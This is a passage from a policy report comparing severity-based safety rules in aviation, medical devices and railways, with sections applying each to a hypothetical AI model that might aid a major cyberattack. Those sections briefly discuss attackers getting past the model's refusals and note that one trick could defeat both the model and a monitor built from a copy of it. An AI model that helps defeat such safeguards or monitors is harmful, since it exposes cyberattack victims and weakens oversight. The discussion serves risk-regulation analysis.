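| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew too busy to be relied on | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

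Only the qualitative targets are legally binding. The numbers are guidance, and the FAA applies them loosely. For the bottom two rows, it may accept a calculated rate three times the target. The scale also stops distinguishing severity at a low death toll, so a failure that kills two people has the same target as one that kills 300.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure while certifying Concorde in the 1960s and writing the rules that followed. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of these accidents, so they wanted a new aircraft's systems to cause fewer than one in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each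 an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each condition separately. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year each over 25 years, or 75 million hours in all. A condition that exactly meets the target has about a 7% chance of happening in that time, which fits the FAA's description of something it does not expect in the life of the fleet. But if there are 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is seven or eight. With 300, it is more than 20, even though every condition meets the target.

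The FAA states that the figures are not goals for the accident rate. Engineers calculate the rates from the failure rates of components rather than measuring them directly, and the result can be badly wrong for a new kind of component. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened on two aircraft, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events so early would have been about one in 20,000.

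In its guidance, the FAA now asks manufacturers for extra caution in the analysis or the design when they can't validate their critical data. A calculated failure rate below one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

### What the rules settle without a number

No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. If one jammed valve could bring down an aircraft, the manufacturer has to assume that the valve will jam and add something that keeps the aircraft flying, even if it can show that such valves jam only once in 100 billion hours. Failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent count as one failure. The only exception is a failure so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule it out, and the FAA does not allow probability calculations in that argument.

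For simple, conventional systems, the FAA may accept engineering judgment alone, even when failure would be catastrophic. The manufacturer cites independent backups and the service record of similar equipment on other aircraft.

Emergency lighting and evacuation slides are exempt from the probability requirement. The FAA found that too many situations can lead to an evacuation to estimate how likely each one is, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Manufacturers must consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage.

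The FAA also considers it infeasible to put a probability on pilots' mistakes. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew, analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly, which effectively sets the chance of a mistake to zero in the calculation.

### Rigour instead of a failure rate for software

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011. It requires more work from programmers the worse the effects of an error could be:

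| Worst effect of an error | Software level | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 | The separate effect of every condition in a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |

Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the throttle is at idle, but the programmer wrote "or". A single test with both conditions true runs the statement, which satisfies the coverage rule for level C, and the program gives the right answer. Adding a test with both conditions false satisfies level B, and the program still gives the right answer. Level A also requires tests in which one condition changes the outcome by itself, and the program fails the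 test with the wheels on the ground and the throttle open because it allows reverse thrust.

DO-178C offers no guidance on models that predict software reliability, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". It also warns engineers not to convert a software level into a failure rate, so Level A does not mean that the software fails once in a billion hours. When engineers calculate the rate of a catastrophic failure condition, they include hardware failures but not errors in the code.

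Such errors can stay hidden for a long time. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that a faulty unit had sent false spikes in one measurement, and that the flight-control software mishandled spikes 1.2 seconds apart. They knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. No practical amount of ordinary test flying would likely have found the software error.

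### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

In August 2024 the FAA changed section 25.1309 for new designs. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the old rules let the agency approve an aircraft on which one undetected failure, combined with a second failure, could be catastrophic. For example, a backup pump might break without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft dependent on the main pump for months.

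Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit the rest. One accepted way to limit them is to keep the chance that a hidden failure is present below one in 1,000. If the backup pump fails once in 100,000 hours, someone has to check it every 100 hours. The main pump may then fail no more than about once in a million hours, which keeps the combined failure rate to one in a billion hours.

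The two figures have separate limits because a weak design can still have a low enough product. A main pump that fails once in 1,000 hours and a backup with a one-in-a-million chance of being broken also give one in a billion. But once the backup has failed, a single common breakdown would cause a disaster, so the new rule forbids the design. The 2024 changes also wrote the ban on catastrophic single failures into the American rule itself, made necessary maintenance checks mandatory, and brought the American requirements closer to Europe's.

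### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS, which tilted the tail's horizontal surface to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply into the airflow. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

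Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so the target was one in 100,000 hours, which a single sensor could meet. Indonesia's accident investigators noted that this rating also meant Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. If Boeing had rated the condition as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have prohibited the design, however reliable the sensor was.

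The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface without simulating a failed sensor. The test pilots therefore didn't face the other alarms that a false reading sets off, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

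During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to reflect changes to MCAS, and that the documents contained no evaluation of it as a complete function. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

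The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. The fault therefore lay partly in the guidelines. More careful programming wouldn't have prevented the crashes, because the software did what Boeing had specified.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The estimate was rough but useful, because it was closer to the truth than the assumption that pilots would always respond correctly. The FAA did not act on it strongly enough. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

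Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once for each event. The FAA's 2024 guidance, written partly in response to a law Congress passed after the crashes, tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and to consider what happens if they respond late. It still treats the probability of a mistake as impossible to calculate.

Boeing never had to meet the one-in-a-billion figure for this failure, so the MAX is poor evidence against it. The case does show that the severity rating determines whether the figure applies. The FAA calls that rating "necessarily qualitative", but Boeing's relied on an unstated judgment that pilots were very unlikely to fail.

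### How much the number explains

Flying has become far safer since British regulators derived the target. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk of death per boarding fell by about 97%.

The target can't explain most of the improvement in the safety record. On the British estimate, eliminating every severe accident caused by systems would have cut the total by only about 10%. The target has also stayed the same since Concorde, while the record has kept improving. The rule may still account for part of the improvement, because newer aircraft carry equipment that warns pilots of high ground and nearby traffic, and that equipment has to be reliable.

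The record is also better than the target allows. Airlines made about 40 million flights in 2024, totaling roughly 90 million hours. A rate of one systems-related catastrophe per 10 million hours would have meant nine that year, but the airlines' trade association counted seven fatal accidents from all causes.

The FAA credits the safety of airliners to the combination of fail-safe design and its own qualitative and numerical guidance. Downer's explanation, that new airliners closely resemble old ones with long records, also fits the evidence. The 787's battery and MCAS both departed from earlier designs, and both went wrong soon after entering service.

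Accident investigation is another likely cause, and the FAA lists several of the investigators' recommendations among the reasons for the 2024 rule. Investigators had asked for more reliable rudder controls after a 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, and for better protection against wear after a worn screw in the tail brought down an Alaska Airlines jet in 2000. The rudder recommendation, made in 1999, took 25 years to reach the general rule, although regulators ordered changes to the 737's rudder much sooner.

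### What European regulators ask of machine learning

DO-178C relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement. Engineers can't do this for a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from its training data. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and in June 2026 it published a further draft of its technical guidance. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present.

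A developer must define the conditions in which the system will work and show that its training and test data represent them. It must also test how well the model performs on new and altered inputs, link the results to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitor the system in service. EASA (2026) summarises these requirements but does not name a failure rate that the model must meet. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether the expected human role is realistic. Boeing's assessment of MCAS misjudged what pilots could realistically do.

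EASA would also restrict where airlines and manufacturers can use AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, the agency says it would at first limit how critical an AI system's task can be. It would also forbid safety-related systems from learning in service, so developers would train them offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical tasks and wants humans to make all the decisions.

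These proposals are not yet binding, and a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. For example, a developer may know that its data must be representative but not how to prove it.

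### Severity-based rules for the AI model

A regulator could apply the aviation approach to the running example without estimating how likely a billion-dollar cyberattack is. It would rate the attack as catastrophic and apply the single-failure rule. The developer would have to assume that somebody will get past the model's refusals, even though all 10,000 test attempts failed. It would therefore need another safeguard to stop the attack, such as staff who watch for attackers and close their accounts.

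The second barrier would have to be independent of the first. If the developer used a copy of the same model to monitor accounts, one trick might defeat both barriers, so their failures would count as one unless the developer could show otherwise. A model that anyone can download would probably fail the rule, because the developer would not control a second barrier.

The developer would also have to work to the strictest standard, with independent checks at each stage. The comparison is weaker here because no one can test every decision inside a language model as programmers test level A code. EASA's approach of keeping AI out of the most critical tasks also doesn't help when the danger comes from what users do with the model's answers.

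The severity rating would need the most scrutiny. A developer could argue for a lower rating on the grounds that companies would detect an attack early and keep the damage to $50 million. Boeing similarly argued that pilots would respond in time. The regulator could require the developer to rate the attack as though the victims responded late, and to repeat the rating whenever the developer gave the model new abilities, such as control of a computer.

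If the regulator assumes that every defence responds late, almost any capable model could contribute to a billion-dollar attack, so nearly all of them would get the highest rating. In aviation, the highest rating applies to only some failures, because most are not catastrophic. To separate the dangerous models from the rest, the regulator would have to decide which attacks are plausible enough to count, which again requires a judgment about probability.

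## Medical devices: judging by severity when probability is unknown

Makers of medical devices often can't estimate how likely a harm is, especially when software could cause it. When they can't, international standards let them judge the risk by how bad the harm would be. For several years, a software standard went further and required makers to assume that the software would fail.

Regulators worldwide recognise ISO 14971 as the main standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The current edition, ISO (2019), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It sets no acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer writes its own criteria. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the companion guide also called ISO/TR 24971, advises manufacturers to write their criteria before they assess the risks, because the results could otherwise influence the criteria.

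### From hazard to harm

A hazard, such as electricity or a powerful drug, causes no harm until somebody is exposed to it. ISO 14971 calls that exposure a hazardous situation. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The probability of harm is P1 multiplied by P2.

Department of Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009), which reproduces the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, gives the example of an insulin pump. A patient carrying static electricity touches the pump, and the discharge disables both the pump and its alarms. The hazardous situation is that the patient is going without insulin and doesn't know it. The harm may be organ damage, coma or death.

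In the companion guide, P1 is the product of the probabilities of the events that lead to the hazardous situation, provided the events are independent. The events in the insulin example are not independent, because one discharge causes both failures.

### What a manufacturer does without a probability

The 2007 edition recommends numerical estimates when the data are good enough. Otherwise, "a good qualitative description is preferable to an inaccurate quantitative description". Its examples of risks whose probability is very hard to estimate include software failure, sabotage, and poorly understood new hazards, such as the infectious agent behind mad cow disease.

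When a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of a harm, it must list the possible consequences and decide what to do from that list. If the worst consequence is trivial, the manufacturer can accept the risk without further controls. If the consequence is severe, the 2007 guidance calls for a reasonable worst-case estimate of the probability, which is sometimes conveniently set to one. The manufacturer then tries to remove the hazard or make the harm less likely or less severe. The companion guide also allows criteria based on severity alone.

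Severity categories should contain no element of probability. This rule addresses Boeing's mistake with MCAS, where it rated a dangerous failure as mild because it expected pilots to respond in time.

### An infusion pump with and without a probability

Suppose a hospital pump feeds a strong painkiller into a patient's vein, and an overdose can stop the patient's breathing. The manufacturer accepts a cause of death only if it kills fewer than one patient per million infusions.

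An infusion pump might deliver too much of a drug because a valve wears out and sticks open. The manufacturer knows how often this happens from testing many valves. The pump might also have a software error that registers one key press as two, so that a nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour gets 100. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described this kind of fault in 2010. The manufacturer doesn't know whether its own software has such an error, so it sets the probability to one. All the other figures in this example are invented.

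| | Worn valve | Software error | Software error, with a separate cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault occurs | 1 in 100,000 | Assumed certain | Assumed certain |
| The cut-off fails | No cut-off | No cut-off | 1 in 100,000 |
| Staff don't stop the pump in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **P1:** the patient gets an overdose | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| **P2:** the overdose is fatal | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
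| Deaths per infusion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 million |

The assumption requires the manufacturer to work out what would protect the patient if the software failed, even though nobody believes that the pump would kill one patient in 50. Here, a simple flow sensor that shuts the pump off without using the main software would do this. A machine could run the roughly 300,000 failure-free trials needed to support the sensor's failure rate.

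The calculation still depends on the staff intervening. If the software error also left the display showing 10, they would have little reason to do so. Without their intervention, the pump with the cut-off would kill one patient in 500,000, twice the manufacturer's limit.

ISO 14971 ranks such safeguards below a design that is safe in itself. If the pump held less than a fatal dose, for example, the manufacturer would not need to estimate the chance of a fatal overdose from a single filling.

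### The 100% rule for software

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, made this assumption mandatory. If a hazard could result from software not doing what its specification required, the manufacturer had to assume that the probability of that failure was 100%.

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, calls the rule highly problematic. Software that recommends a medicine, for example, may have no hardware to catch a wrong answer. If the manufacturer has to assume that the answer is always wrong, the risk will rarely be acceptable. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, says the rule was meant only for sorting software into safety classes, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

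A 2015 amendment settled the matter in his favour. According to the Johner Institute, the standard still sets the probability of software failure to one, but only "in determining the software safety classification". Elsewhere in the risk analysis, a manufacturer may use a more realistic figure.

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the text of the amendment, defines three classes by the worst harm that could follow once controls outside the software have done their work:

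| Class | What a software failure could still cause | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Write requirements and test the whole system |
| B | Unacceptable risk of an injury that isn't serious | Also plan how the parts fit together, and test them |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | Also write a detailed design for each unit of code |

As in aviation, the worse the possible outcome, the more rigorous the programming must be. Software that could contribute to a hazardous situation starts in class C, according to a decision tree in LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* (2018). The manufacturer can lower the class by adding protection outside the software. The original standard accepted only hardware protection, but since 2015 a separate software system or a medical procedure can also count.

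In the example, the pump's software would be in class C without the cut-off and could move to class A with it. The manufacturer could also argue for a lower class because nurses check the dose. That argument depends on an estimate of how often nurses notice an error, so a probability can still affect the class even though the manufacturer must assume the software fails.

### Looking for faults or estimating their frequency

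The IEC technical report *Medical device software* (IEC/TR 80002-1, 2009) advises manufacturers to concentrate on finding faults that could be dangerous. Software failures are systematic, so manufacturers usually have to judge the resulting risks on severity alone.

For the pump, engineers would start from the overdose and work back through everything in the software that could cause it, including a key press that registers twice. They would then look for ways to interrupt that sequence. The pump could require the nurse to confirm an unusually high rate, and the cut-off could stop the flow if the nurse confirmed it by mistake. Engineers can remove a fault once they find it, but they wouldn't know what to change if they knew only that such faults affect one infusion in 10,000.

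The Johner Institute accepts that estimates are difficult but thinks manufacturers can at least get the order of magnitude right. It suggests that new software should fail no more than once in 100 uses if the developers follow good methods and their tests run nearly all the code. It offers this as a rule of thumb, without data that establish the figure.

Such a modest claim can be tested, since about 300 realistic trials without a failure would support it. If it held, the pump with the cut-off would kill one patient in 50 million instead of one in 500,000, even with no help from the staff, and would meet the manufacturer's limit. Without the cut-off, even a 1% failure rate would give one death in 5,000 infusions if staff stopped nine overdoses in ten, so the manufacturer needs the cut-off whether it assumes a failure rate of 1% or 100%.

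### Exploitability in place of a history of attacks

An attacker might also change the pump's dose over the hospital network. In its cybersecurity guidance, finalised in 2023 and since updated, the FDA treats the likelihood of such an attack as impossible to quantify from past data or modelling. It advises manufacturers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness. This depends, for example, on whether the attacker needs a password, special skill or physical access to the pump.

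In 2015 the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump because someone could take control of it through a hospital's network and change the dose. The agency knew of no case in which this had happened, so it had no past attacks from which to estimate the probability of another.

Manufacturers can also use exploitability to rank weaknesses that could all kill a patient. A weakness that anyone on the network can exploit is more urgent than one that requires opening the pump's case. However, the rating doesn't measure how many people want to attack the pump, and it can change suddenly if someone publishes a working method of attack. For a device not yet on sale, the FDA lets manufacturers either assume the worst about factors they can't assess or justify a milder rating.

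### Devices that use machine learning

Some devices now use machine learning, for example to find tumours in scans. BS/AAMI 34971, a 2023 guide from British and American standards bodies, applies the ISO 14971 process to such devices and covers hazards such as biased training data and users who trust the device too much.

Failure rates can be easier to estimate for these devices than for conventional software, because ordinary mistakes are common enough to count. If a program misses 50 of 1,000 tumours in a test, its makers can estimate that it misses about 5%, as long as the test patients resemble the patients it will be used on. But they can't estimate how often it will fail on a type of patient that the test left out.

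Updates could make the test results obsolete. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes to the model, how it will test each one, and why the benefits will outweigh the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

European standards bodies are extending similar methods to other AI systems. A draft standard of May 2026, which iTeh's *AI Risk Management* reproduces in part, also traces risk from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. It covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

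### When to stop adding controls

Judging by severity prevents a manufacturer from dismissing a fatal overdose on a guess that it is unlikely. But the manufacturer can't tell from severity alone which of two possible causes of death to fix first. It also can't tell when to stop adding safeguards, because an overdose is just as fatal after ten safeguards as before.

Under the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers can stop reducing a risk when further measures are no longer practicable. Extra alarms can confuse staff, and too many warnings can hide the important ones. Manufacturers can also consider cost, since duplicating every critical part of a defibrillator might make it too expensive to sell, but they can't use cost to justify an unnecessary risk. European law now requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk.

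If the remaining risk still exceeds the manufacturer's criteria, the manufacturer must abandon the design unless the device's medical benefits outweigh the risk. The Department of Standards Malaysia gives the example of cochlear implants, which restore some hearing and have to work for decades inside the body. Manufacturers cannot practically test every part for that long. They instead weigh the chance of failure, including their uncertainty about that chance, against the likely improvement in hearing, and for some implants the risk will be too great.

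The pump that kills one patient in 500,000 under the 100% assumption exceeds the manufacturer's limit. Suppose no further safeguard is practicable, and giving the same drug by hand kills one patient in 200,000. The manufacturer could then justify the pump because it would save lives even under that pessimistic assumption.

This comparison requires only an upper bound on the probability. The manufacturer can defend the bound because it comes mainly from the cut-off, which engineers can test. Without a bound, the manufacturer could not show that the pump was better than an injection. ISO 14971 provides no standard way to estimate benefits, so two manufacturers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

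### Assuming that the AI model fails

A regulator could apply the 100% rule to the running example by assuming that the model gives enough help for a major cyberattack every time somebody tries. With a million attempts a year and one attack for every 1,000 cases of help, there would be 1,000 billion-dollar attacks a year. The total of $1 trillion is about twice the estimated yearly cost of all cybercrime. The assumption also conflicts with the developer's 10,000 clean tests.

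Taken literally, the rule would also create a new testing problem. If the limit were one attack in 1,000 years, the team monitoring for attackers could miss at most one attacker in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three million exercises without a miss, as many trials as testing the model itself would take.

A reasonable worst case, which the 2007 guidance also permits, is more useful:

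| Assumed cases of sufficient help each year | Attackers the team may miss | Exercises needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (every attempt) | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 10,000 (a method that works spreads widely) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 300 (the upper bound from testing) | 1 in 300 | 900 |

The developer could probably run 900 exercises, but a cautious regulator might choose the middle row because attackers share methods that work. The regulator would then be judging probability, though more openly than a developer who calls the risk "low".

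Exploitability would help the regulator compare models. Two models might both pass the 10,000 tests, but skilled testers might get past one model's refusals in 20 minutes and need 200 hours for the other's. The regulator could require stronger safeguards for the first model without estimating how many people will attack it.

Benefit-risk judgment is harder to transfer from medicine to AI. A patient who accepts the risk of a pump usually gets the benefit too, and can often choose another treatment. The possible victims of a cyberattack may gain nothing from the AI model and can't refuse the risk, so a public body would have to weigh benefits against risks on their behalf.

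## Railways: codes, comparison and calculation as alternatives

European railways can show that a hazard is acceptable without estimating its probability. Under the EU's common safety method, a company that changes something on a main-line railway may follow a recognised code, match a similar system already in use, or estimate the risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out the method, and the European Commission added numerical targets for some equipment to it in 2015.

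*Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) describes the EU rail agency's preparations to review its safety methods. Britain kept the method when it left the EU and was due to update its version during 2026, according to *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, a handbook from RSSB, the rail industry's standards body.

### The three routes

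Under the regulation, the "proposer" is whoever makes the change, usually a train operator, a track owner or a manufacturer. The proposer lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard and chooses codes, comparison or calculation to assess each one.

A code of practice must be widely recognised in the railway industry and relevant to the hazard. A proposer who uses a code from aviation must justify it to an independent assessor. Once a suitable code controls a hazard, the proposer can treat the risk as acceptable and need not analyse it further.

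A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, connections to other equipment, operating conditions and surroundings must be similar to those of the new system. Where the new system differs, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe as the reference system.

Explicit risk estimation is compulsory for hazards that the other two routes don't cover, and optional for the rest. The estimate can be in words, numbers or both. It must be accurate enough that minor changes in the assumptions don't lead to significantly different safety requirements.

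Jovicic (2017) stresses in the EU rail agency's *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* that calculation has no priority over codes or comparison. Jovicic adds that railways are too complex and varied for a single acceptable level of risk to cover everything that affects safety. Railways also have a long record to draw on. The European Commission noted in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), which introduced the first version of the method, that all three routes had already worked in practice. If a design rule has prevented a known kind of derailment for decades, that record is probably better evidence than a new calculation.

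Codes and comparison still depend on a judgment about risk, one already made by the engineers who wrote the code or the authority that approved the earlier system.

### Who checks the proposer

According to ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, an independent assessor checks that the list of hazards appears complete, that the proposer applied each route correctly, and that the finished system meets the resulting safety requirements. The assessor can't tell the proposer which route to use.

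The assessor has limited power. The proposer usually appoints the assessor, who may work for the same company but report to different managers. A proposer that disagrees with the assessor's report can go ahead if it records its reasons, although some equipment also needs the regulator's authorisation.

The full process applies only to changes that the proposer judges "significant". The proposer has to consider the worst credible failure, how new and complex the change is, and whether it could monitor and reverse the change. The assessor can't question this decision, though ORR may check how the proposer reached it. According to slides from the *CSMRA Lessons learned panel session* (2021) held by SaRS, a British society of safety engineers, 2–3% of changes were classed as significant, and companies deliberately misused the significance test to avoid the process and its independent assessor.

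### Numerical targets for electronic equipment

The 2015 amendment set two targets for electrical and electronic systems, including programmable ones. If a failure could directly cause an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the failure should happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is once in 10 million hours. "Directly" means that nothing else has to fail first. Once the proposer has shown that a system meets its target and has controlled the other causes of failure, the proposer does not have to reduce that risk further.

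The targets help countries accept each other's assessments. A country that wants a stricter target needs a formal national rule and must show that it is maintaining its existing level of safety. A proposer may use a weaker target if other safeguards make up the difference. For example, if a separate system would stop the train in 99 of every 100 such failures, one failure in 10 million hours gives the same accident rate as one in a billion hours without that system.

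The targets don't apply to a whole railway, to staffing and operating rules, or to purely mechanical parts such as axles, for which Jovicic prefers codes or comparison. They also cover only random failures. Jovicic writes that systematic failures "cannot be quantified" but considers controlling them at least as important. Proposers usually use safety integrity levels to control them.

### Safety integrity levels

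A safety integrity level combines a maximum rate of dangerous random failures with a set of methods for preventing systematic faults. EN 50126 covers the safety of a railway system throughout its life, and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling. EN 50128 covered software until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. These standards use the same rates for continuously operating functions as IEC 61508, the general industrial standard:

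| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in a million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours |

Engineers can calculate the hardware's failure rate from records of how often its components fail. For software, the standards list techniques such as code reviews, test coverage and mathematical proof, and recommend more of them at higher levels. The standards also require people other than the programmers to check the work.

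Engineers disagree about whether following the methods for a level justifies claiming that level's failure rate. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, argued that nobody had shown a reliable link between following a development process and the quality of the resulting software. The best result he knew of was about one defect per 25,000 lines of code, in a smart-card project of 100,000 lines. That is about four defects in total, but a defect count does not measure how often the defects would cause a dangerous failure. He accepted that mathematical methods eliminate whole classes of error but recommended giving up claims of extremely low failure rates.

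Defenders can answer that the standards don't make such a claim for software. As Ladkin (2015) himself points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, IEC 61508 sets failure rates for complete safety functions and treats software failures as systematic. On this reading, "level 4 software" means only that programmers used the level 4 methods.

This defence is consistent, but it means the published rate covers only part of the danger. The EU regulation obscures this by calling for processes "commensurate with" the numerical target, as though a certain amount of checking corresponded to one failure in a billion hours. EN 50128 recommended almost the same software techniques for levels 3 and 4, although their rates differ by a factor of ten, so the techniques can't account for the difference.

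### Replacing a signalling system

Suppose a track owner replaces markers beside the line with instructions on a screen in the driver's cab. ORR gives this kind of change as an example of a significant change. One hazard is that the new system shows the track ahead as clear when another train is on it. The figures below are invented.

To use the first route, the owner follows the EU's technical specifications for train control, which can serve as a code for the hazards they cover. The assessor checks that the specifications cover this hazard on this line. If the line has an unusual junction that they don't address, the owner must use one of the other routes to deal with the hazards there.

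For a comparison, the owner might point to 50 identical installations that have run elsewhere for eight years without a dangerous failure. That is about 3.5 million hours, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly one in 1.2 million hours with 95% confidence, but far too few to show a rate as low as one in a billion hours. ORR therefore warns that service history alone is unlikely to prove a system of this kind safe enough. The owner must also show that the new installation has the same backups, engineering principles and quality controls as the existing ones.

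Assessors also need to check the software's surroundings. Ladkin's 2015 paper describes software whose developers had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS, but which stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

To calculate the risk, the owner starts from the target of one in a billion hours, because the failure could directly cause a collision. The system has two computers, each of which develops a dangerous fault once in 100,000 hours. They compare results regularly and stop the trains if they disagree, so the danger comes from both being faulty before a comparison reveals the first fault:

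| Assumption | Both computers wrong together | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault remains hidden for one hour | 1 in 5 billion hours | Yes |
| A fault remains hidden for ten hours | 1 in 500 million hours | No |
| One hour, but one fault in 1,000 affects both computers identically | About 1 in 100 million hours | No |

The last row shows how much depends on the computers being independent. Since minor changes in assumptions aren't supposed to change the requirements much, the owner would do better to remove shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, than to argue about how rare they are. If both computers run the same program, a software error can also make both give wrong results at once. The table leaves this out, so the owner has to deal with it through the level 4 methods and independent review.

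The owner can mix these routes, using the specifications for most hazards and calculating only for the junction.

### "Globally at least as good" and ALARP

As a general principle, France requires a new or modified rail system to be "globally at least as good" (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) as comparable existing ones. "Globally" refers to the total risk, so a system may be worse in one respect if improvements elsewhere make up for it. If the old signalling led to one death in collisions and four at level crossings per century, and the new signalling would lead to two of each, the new signalling passes because total deaths fall from five to four, even though deaths in collisions double. The EU's comparison route is stricter in such cases if the owner applies it to each hazard separately.

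Britain's ALARP duty instead depends on whether a further reduction in risk is worth its cost. Suppose the old and new signalling would each lead to one death over 50 years, and a £20,000 modification to the new system would halve its risk. The French principle doesn't require the modification. But if preventing a death is worth £2 million, the modification is worth £1 million, so ALARP requires it. The French principle can be stricter when matching the old system is very expensive, because it makes no allowance for cost.

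The two duties differ less in practice than this suggests. ORR doesn't normally ask for more evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable if a proposer has applied any of the three routes correctly. A British company that follows an established code therefore seldom has to compare costs and benefits from scratch.

### The three routes for an AI model

ORR is preparing guidance on how the existing duties apply to AI used on railways, and *Impact of ROGS* gives the end of 2026 as the publication date. A general-purpose model like the one in the running example is harder to assess, because none of the three routes can yet deal with its main hazard.

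Developers have no code they could follow to keep a model from enabling a billion-dollar cyberattack. The EU's Code of Practice is widely recognised, but it describes how a company should assess and manage its risks and doesn't specify safeguards known to control them. By contrast, following a railway code can be enough to show that a hazard is acceptable, because similar railways have used the code successfully. Codes could still cover narrower hazards, such as theft of the model from the developer's computers, for which ordinary security standards exist.

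An earlier model is a poor reference system if the new one has new abilities. For example, two models were the first to complete Anterola and colleagues' simulated network attack. Years of safe use of the models that failed to complete it would be little evidence of how dangerous those two are. Comparison works better for a smaller or cheaper model that does no better than its predecessor on any dangerous task, provided its safeguards are as strong and the developer offers it in the same way.

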